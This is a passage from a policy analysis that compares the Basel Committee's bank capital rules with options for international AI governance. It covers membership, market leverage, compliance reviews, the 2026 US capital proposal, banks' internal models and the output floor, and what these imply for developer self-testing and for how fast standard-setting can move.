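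Basel I is the best answer to these complaints, because governments adopted it even though its measure of risk was crude. As Oatley points out, a loan to a top-rated corporation carried the same risk weight as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Banks also repackaged assets to reduce their capital requirements without reducing their risk. The Federal Reserve estimated that securities used in this way came to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest US banks. Even so, the Committee was able to start with a simple ratio and improve it. A crude measure is riskier for AI, however, because bank capital absorbs losses even when the risk weights are wrong. If regulators set a compute threshold too high, a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny.

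An AI committee could instead begin with procedures. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Many governments already want developers to test models before release and report serious incidents, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. For banks, Oatley similarly recommended broad international principles, national rules to carry them out, and a review of each country's rules. However, reviewers could confirm that a country requires tests without knowing whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

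Procedures may nevertheless be the usual place to start. Herring compares banking with public health, where countries first exchanged information and agreed on how to classify diseases. Joint action against epidemics came only once they agreed on what would work. The process took nearly a century, although every country wanted to stop epidemics from the start.

### A small group that can agree

When the Committee began, banks from the G10 countries, Luxembourg and Switzerland accounted for roughly 90% of international banking. Securities regulators began cooperating later and progressed more slowly, which Herring attributes partly to a membership of more than 115 jurisdictions with very different traditions.

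Frontier AI is even more concentrated. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. American companies make the strongest public models, and Chinese companies make the strongest of those that anyone can download. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would therefore cover most of the frontier.

The United States and China, however, may find it harder to agree than the dozen allies on the Basel Committee did. In the 1980s the United States and Britain could settle on a text and press the others to accept it. Neither the United States nor China has that kind of power over the other, and either could block a decision that required consensus. Trager and colleagues observe that the nuclear inspectorate was easier to run because the major powers all wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, whereas their interests in AI regulation partly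 conflict.

China's place on the Basel Committee shows that American and Chinese officials can work on detailed technical standards together. This is limited evidence that they could do so for AI, because China joined only in 2009, when the Committee and its methods were decades old, and neither government treats bank capital as a source of military advantage. There are some signs of agreement on AI itself. According to a GCSP commentary, the US Treasury secretary said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. GCSP also finds that governments with very different political systems worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Sharing these worries is still far from agreeing on a rule, and GCSP has reason to stress the common ground because its commentary promotes a report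 that calls for an international compact.

A club of leading states also has a legitimacy problem, because the people it leaves out would have to live with its decisions. Critics have long made this complaint about banking, and *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) argues that the Committee's institutional structure is flawed. Fort rates three possible memberships for an AI standard-setting group:

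| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK and EU | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad range of countries | Low | High | Low |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, but they illustrate the difficulty that the smallest clubs, which can act quickly, have the least claim to speak for everyone else.

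Excluded countries may also suspect that safety rules are meant to keep them behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One study it covers concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. India and many poorer countries already treat AI governance as a question of access to frontier models. A club that offered them only restrictions would probably get little cooperation from them.

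The Basel Committee grew from the G10 to 28 jurisdictions, a precedent that defenders of a small start can cite. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a few countries if necessary and reserving some seats for states without frontier developers. But the Basel Committee's early members had already written the basic rules by the time others joined, so admitting countries later only partly makes up for excluding them at the start.

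Britain has proposed working through a larger group, the G20. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. It also has a history of giving political direction to financial regulators. In 2009 it told the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates them, to work out how a giant bank could fail without spreading damage abroad. The Manchester Compact could give similar direction on AI, but specialists would still have to decide what counts as an independent check and which models need one.

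### Losing business by staying out

Foreign banks need permission to operate in New York or London, which gives the host country leverage. The Committee strengthened that leverage in 1992, after the collapse of BCCI, an international bank that had escaped proper supervision for most of its existence. If a bank's home country did not supervise it adequately, host authorities now had a responsibility to act and could restrict the bank or shut it out.

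AI companies can reach foreign customers without opening an office abroad. A government could still require certification for access to its market, as Trager and colleagues propose, but this would do little about open-weight models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, and that export controls help only at certain chokepoints.

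Advanced chips are the most promising chokepoint, because a few companies in a few countries dominate their supply. A country that could not buy them would find it much harder to train a frontier model. But chips can be smuggled or resold. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned the head of Nvidia over allegations that a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips to China; he said he had been unaware of it. Trager and colleagues caution that better algorithms might let developers build dangerous systems with older chips.

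A more basic difference is who can exclude whom. In the 1980s the United States wanted a capital standard and had the market power to press for it. It now has the leading AI developers and great influence over the supply of chips, so it could press other countries to accept an AI standard. But if it stayed out, the others would have much less leverage over it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreign users, and Washington acted without reference to any international standard.

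The EU's large market gives it some leverage, which it has used against the United States before. In the early 2000s, European authorities threatened to make the five biggest American investment banks set up separate European holding companies unless a competent authority supervised each group as a whole. The US Securities and Exchange Commission took on this supervision in 2004, with no experience of it, and applied capital rules similar to Basel II. The banks had more capital than these rules required and, by Herring's account, quickly increased their borrowing, though researchers dispute how much the rule change contributed to the increase. Lehman Brothers, one of the five, went bankrupt in 2008.

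## How well Basel rules have been followed, and what that implies for AI

Lehman Brothers failed while applying capital rules similar to Basel II, so adopting a Basel accord does not guarantee safe banks. The accords' record depends on whether countries adopted the rules, whether banks followed them in substance, and whether banking became safer. Most Committee members have adopted the rules, though increasingly late. Banks often met them on paper without reducing their risk, particularly when they could measure that risk themselves. Banks hold much more capital than before the 2007–09 crisis, but it is harder to say how much safer Basel has made them.

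### Peer assessments

Since 2012 the Committee has run peer assessments, in which officials from other members compare a country's regulations with the agreed standard. *Just get it done* (Esho, 2025), a speech by the Committee's secretary general, says that members volunteer for review and that the process works by consensus. Reviewers identify each departure from the standard, judge how much it matters, and assign one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. In December 2025 the United Kingdom's rules on stable funding and large exposures received the second-highest grade, "largely compliant" (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio*, 2025).

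A poor grade carries no penalty, but the Committee publishes the report, and Esho expects investors to take departures from the Basel rules into account when they compare banks. In 2014 reviewers graded the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because the EU had exempted many derivatives from a capital charge, but the EU kept the exemption.

Reviewers have now covered every member's original Basel III rules on capital, liquidity and large exposures. They began reviewing the newer standards in 2025, and the Basel Committee has scheduled the last of its reports on the United States for the second quarter of 2029.

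### Which countries have adopted the final rules

By Esho's account, every member has implemented the first part of Basel III, agreed between 2010 and 2014. The second part, agreed between 2017 and 2019, changes how banks calculate risk-weighted assets. The Committee counted its adoption at the end of September 2025, leaving out Russia:

| Final Basel III standard | Share of the 27 members applying it |
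|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 80% |
| Changes in the value of derivatives as counterparties become riskier | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk, meaning losses on trading | Nearly 40% |

Only about a third of members had implemented every revised standard, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. Esho plays down the gaps, noting that the two most delayed standards typically account for only about 5% of risk-weighted assets. But the one-third figure counts every jurisdiction equally, and the United States was among those that had not applied the final rules.

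The market-risk standard has had the longest delays:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | The Committee adopts new market-risk rules |
| December 2017 | The Committee agrees the main final reforms, and its oversight body asks it to review the market-risk rules |
| January 2019 | The Committee publishes the corrected market-risk rules |
| January 2022 | Original start date for the final reforms, which the Committee postpones by a year because of the pandemic |
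| January 2023 | New start date, which the US, EU and UK all miss |
| January 2025 | The EU applies the final reforms except for market risk |
| March 2026 | US regulators publish a new proposal, replacing one from July 2023 |
| January 2027 | Planned start of most UK rules and of the EU's market-risk rules |
| January 2028 | Planned start of UK rules on market-risk models |

### The 2026 US proposal

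Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, first sought to raise capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%, and later by 9%, Banking Dive reports. His successor, Michelle Bowman, proposed a much milder version in March 2026. The Fed's board approved it for consultation six to one, with Barr dissenting.

In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counts more than 20 "material downward deviations" from Basel III. He objects most strongly to the treatment of trading, where the proposal drops the limit on how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. He fears that other countries will follow and start a "race to the bottom". He calculates that the proposals and other recent changes would together cut the largest banks' requirements by 6%, or $60 billion.

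In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026) defends the package and calls its deviations from the Basel text modest. US law forbids regulators to rely on external credit ratings when they set risk weights, so she thinks they could never have copied the text exactly. She says the most significant deviation makes American rules stricter, because it would stop US banks from using internal models for credit risk. She also argues that excessive requirements push lending from banks to less regulated firms, and she rejects "blind adherence" to an international standard.

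Barr and Bowman are partly counting different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that the Basel part alone would make the largest banks hold 1.6% more capital, but that other recent rules would more than offset the increase. Some of those rules relax requirements that exceeded the Basel minimum, which a country can do without breaching the accord. The change to trading models, however, goes below what the Committee agreed.

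The proposal is not yet final. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month, Reuters reported (Schroeder, 2026).

### How Britain and the EU responded

British regulators had planned to apply the rules from January 2026. In January 2025 they delayed this by a year to allow "greater clarity to emerge" about American plans, according to MNI's *BOE* (2025). They later postponed the rules on market-risk models until 2028 and proposed changes to bring them closer to those of other major trading centres. Sam Woods, who heads the UK's bank regulator, said in a Bank of England news release that the extra time allowed the regulator to take account of how others were implementing the rules.

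The EU had already written this possibility into law. If other countries depart significantly from the market-risk standard, the European Commission may delay the EU's version by up to two years or soften it for up to three. It used both years of delay. In June 2026, the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) set out a softer version to run from January 2027 to the end of 2029, citing uncertainty and divergence "particularly in the US". A bank whose market-risk requirement would rise under the new rules may apply a multiplier that cancels the increase. The EU would then have adopted the standard but postponed its main effect on those banks.

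So far, this falls short of the race to the bottom that Barr fears. The EU's relief is temporary and covers only trading, and the EU has applied the other final standards since 2025. But both British and European officials gave American delay as a reason for their own.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Basel II let banks use internal models, with their supervisor's approval, in place of Basel I's crude risk weights. In the most advanced version, a bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default and how much the bank would lose if that happened, and a formula turned those estimates into a risk weight. Banks had been using their own models for market risk since the 1990s.

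Banks knew their borrowers better than supervisors did, so there was a good case for using their estimates. But a bank that estimated lower risk faced a lower capital requirement, which let it make more loans with the same shareholders' money.

In 2013 the Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical borrowers. Differences between their models were enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark, although much of the variation in real banks' risk weights reflected differences in what they held. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found in German loan records that banks' models systematically predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. Banks also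 charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their regulatory figures implied.

During the 2007–09 crisis, Esho recounts, investors lost confidence in risk-weighted ratios, the official measure of bank strength, and compared banks by simple leverage instead. The crisis also exposed how little capital banks held against trading losses. It was an imperfect test of Basel II, because many countries had only just introduced it and large American commercial banks were still using Basel I. The Committee did not make its main correction to the models until the 2017 reforms, and for over 40% of members the final standards took effect only in the year to September 2025.

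#### The output floor

The output floor limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 under the standard method and 40 under its own model. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it needs capital of 8 by the standard method but only 3.2 by its model. A floor of 72.5% means the bank must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, so it needs 5.8. If its model gave 80 instead, the bank would already be above the floor and would need 6.4.

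The first bank therefore gains nothing by lowering its modelled figure from 72.5 to 40. It can still save up to 27.5% compared with the standard method, whether or not its loans are that much safer. The floor also depends on the standard risk weights being roughly right. Because it applies to the bank's total, a very low estimate for one group of loans may go uncorrected if the estimates for its other loans are high enough.

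For trading, the US proposal removes the floor and makes the result of the standard method a ceiling. Suppose a bank did nothing but trade and needed capital of 10 by the standard method. If its own model gave 4, Basel III would require 7.25 and the US proposal would require 4. If its model gave 14, Basel III would require 14 and the US proposal would require 10.

### Whether banks became safer

Hernández de Cos, drawing largely on the Committee's 2022 evaluation of its post-crisis reforms, reports that large international banks' core capital has risen from less than 10% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to 14.3%. Their equity also rose from 3.5% to 6.1% of total assets, a measure that does not depend on risk weights. The weakest banks improved most, which supports the view that the reforms caused the improvement. Some banks lent less at first, but total lending grew in most countries.

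The evidence on the new liquidity rules is weaker, and the evaluation was a self-assessment. Hernández de Cos credits government and central bank support, as well as the stronger banks, for the system's survival of the pandemic and the 2023 banking turmoil. He acknowledges several gaps. Banks were reluctant to use some of their capital buffers in the pandemic, although the buffers existed for that purpose. In 2023 depositors withdrew money faster than authorities were prepared for, and banks outside the top tier proved important enough to endanger others. Governments have also done much less to strengthen the rules for non-bank financial firms than for banks.

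Some critics think the minimum was always far too low. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue in *The Bankers' New Clothes* that banks should fund 20% to 30% of their total assets with equity, and that bankers have used misleading claims about the cost of capital to resist this. Hernández de Cos responds to such criticism by saying that most estimates of the ideal level fall within the range of current requirements, though he warns that the estimates vary widely with their assumptions. Barr worries that regulators are now giving up some of what they gained. In June 2026 he warned that deregulation might raise lending and profits for a while but make crises more likely (summarised in Orrick's *Fed Governor Barr issues warning on bank deregulation and nonbank risks*, 2026).

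Bank lobbies have pressed for softer rules. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Statement on Vice Chair Barr Announcement* objected that Barr's original plan had no cost-benefit analysis and that his revised version might be only "a haircut on faulty math". In Europe, AFME (2026), which represents banks in wholesale markets, welcomed the EU's multiplier. The effect of the lobbying is harder to show, because the Fed's leadership changed between the American proposals and Bowman has her own reasons for a milder rule.

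Banks also supply many of the figures in the debate. In a sample of 29 large banks, the median estimate of how much the final reforms would raise minimum capital fell from about 8% in 2017 to roughly zero by the end of 2024. Esho thinks some banks changed what they held and some had exaggerated the likely effect. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate of 1.8% for the largest banks.

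### Developers' tests and developers' expertise

An AI developer that tests its own model is much like a bank using an internal model. It knows the system best, but it also profits from a reassuring result. Its staff could get that result without lying, by choosing favorable tests from among reasonable ones or by ending the search for problems sooner than an outsider would. This is an inference from banking, though Mehta's proposed standard scoring table rests on a similar concern.

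An AI version of the output floor might use standard tests run by an independent body. If those tests rated a model as high-risk for biological misuse, the developer's own evidence could lower the rating by at most one level. As with the banking floor, this would work only if the standard tests were good.

Errors may also be harder to find in AI. Researchers could compare German banks' predictions with thousands of actual defaults, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The German interest rates suggest that regulators could also compare what a company tells them with how it protects its own interests. For example, if a developer calls a model safe for public release, a regulator could ask how the company restricts the same model internally.

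Regulators who depend on developers for technical knowledge will probably depend on them for cost estimates too. Given the banks' overestimates, a government would be sensible to get an independent opinion before accepting a developer's claim that a testing rule would delay releases by six months. That takes expert staff, and governments can cut staff without changing any international standard. Barr says the Fed has reduced its supervisory staff by over 30%.

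Esho argues that written rules can never be as sensitive to risk as supervisors are, and that complex rules become as easy to game as simple ones. If the same is true of AI, governments would do better to spend money on skilled inspectors with access to the models than to keep adding detail to the rules.

### When a leading state weakens a common rule

When the United States fell behind on adopting the Basel market risk rules, Britain and the EU waited and then softened their own rules rather than shut out American banks. This suggests something similar could happen with AI. If the United States weakened an agreed testing standard, developers elsewhere would point to their American competitors and ask their own governments for the same relief. Frontier AI is more concentrated than banking, so one government's decision would affect a larger share of the industry.

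Trade limits like those Trager and colleagues propose would put the cost on companies in the country that departed from the standard. Countries that could not agree on such limits might still restrict how far members may relax their own rules in response to a departure. They could, for example, allow delays to paperwork but not to tests for the most dangerous capabilities. The EU's law has time limits of this kind, though they still allow several years of weaker requirements.

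### Whether a committee could keep up

Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The Basel Committee's consultation period alone is normally 90 days, and the EU plans to start applying the Committee's new market-risk rules eleven years after their first version. An AI standard that named particular models or capability scores could be out of date before any country adopted it.

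Ho and colleagues reply to this objection that smaller groups of states, or expert bodies with faster procedures, could act first. The Committee's response to frontier AI shows how quickly a group can act when it stops short of setting a standard. At their May 2026 meeting, members discussed how malicious use of frontier models could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks on banks. The Basel Committee (2026) said it would keep monitoring developments and share what supervisors learned, which requires no new law in any country.

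The Basel Committee had finished the final Basel III rules by 2019, and most of the delay since then has come from national adoption, which a faster expert body would not by itself speed up. For AI, countries could try to avoid this delay by passing a law once that requires developers to run whichever tests an expert body currently lists. The body could then replace an outdated test within weeks. But legislatures would have to give outside experts some control over the content of national rules, which Basel's members have never done.
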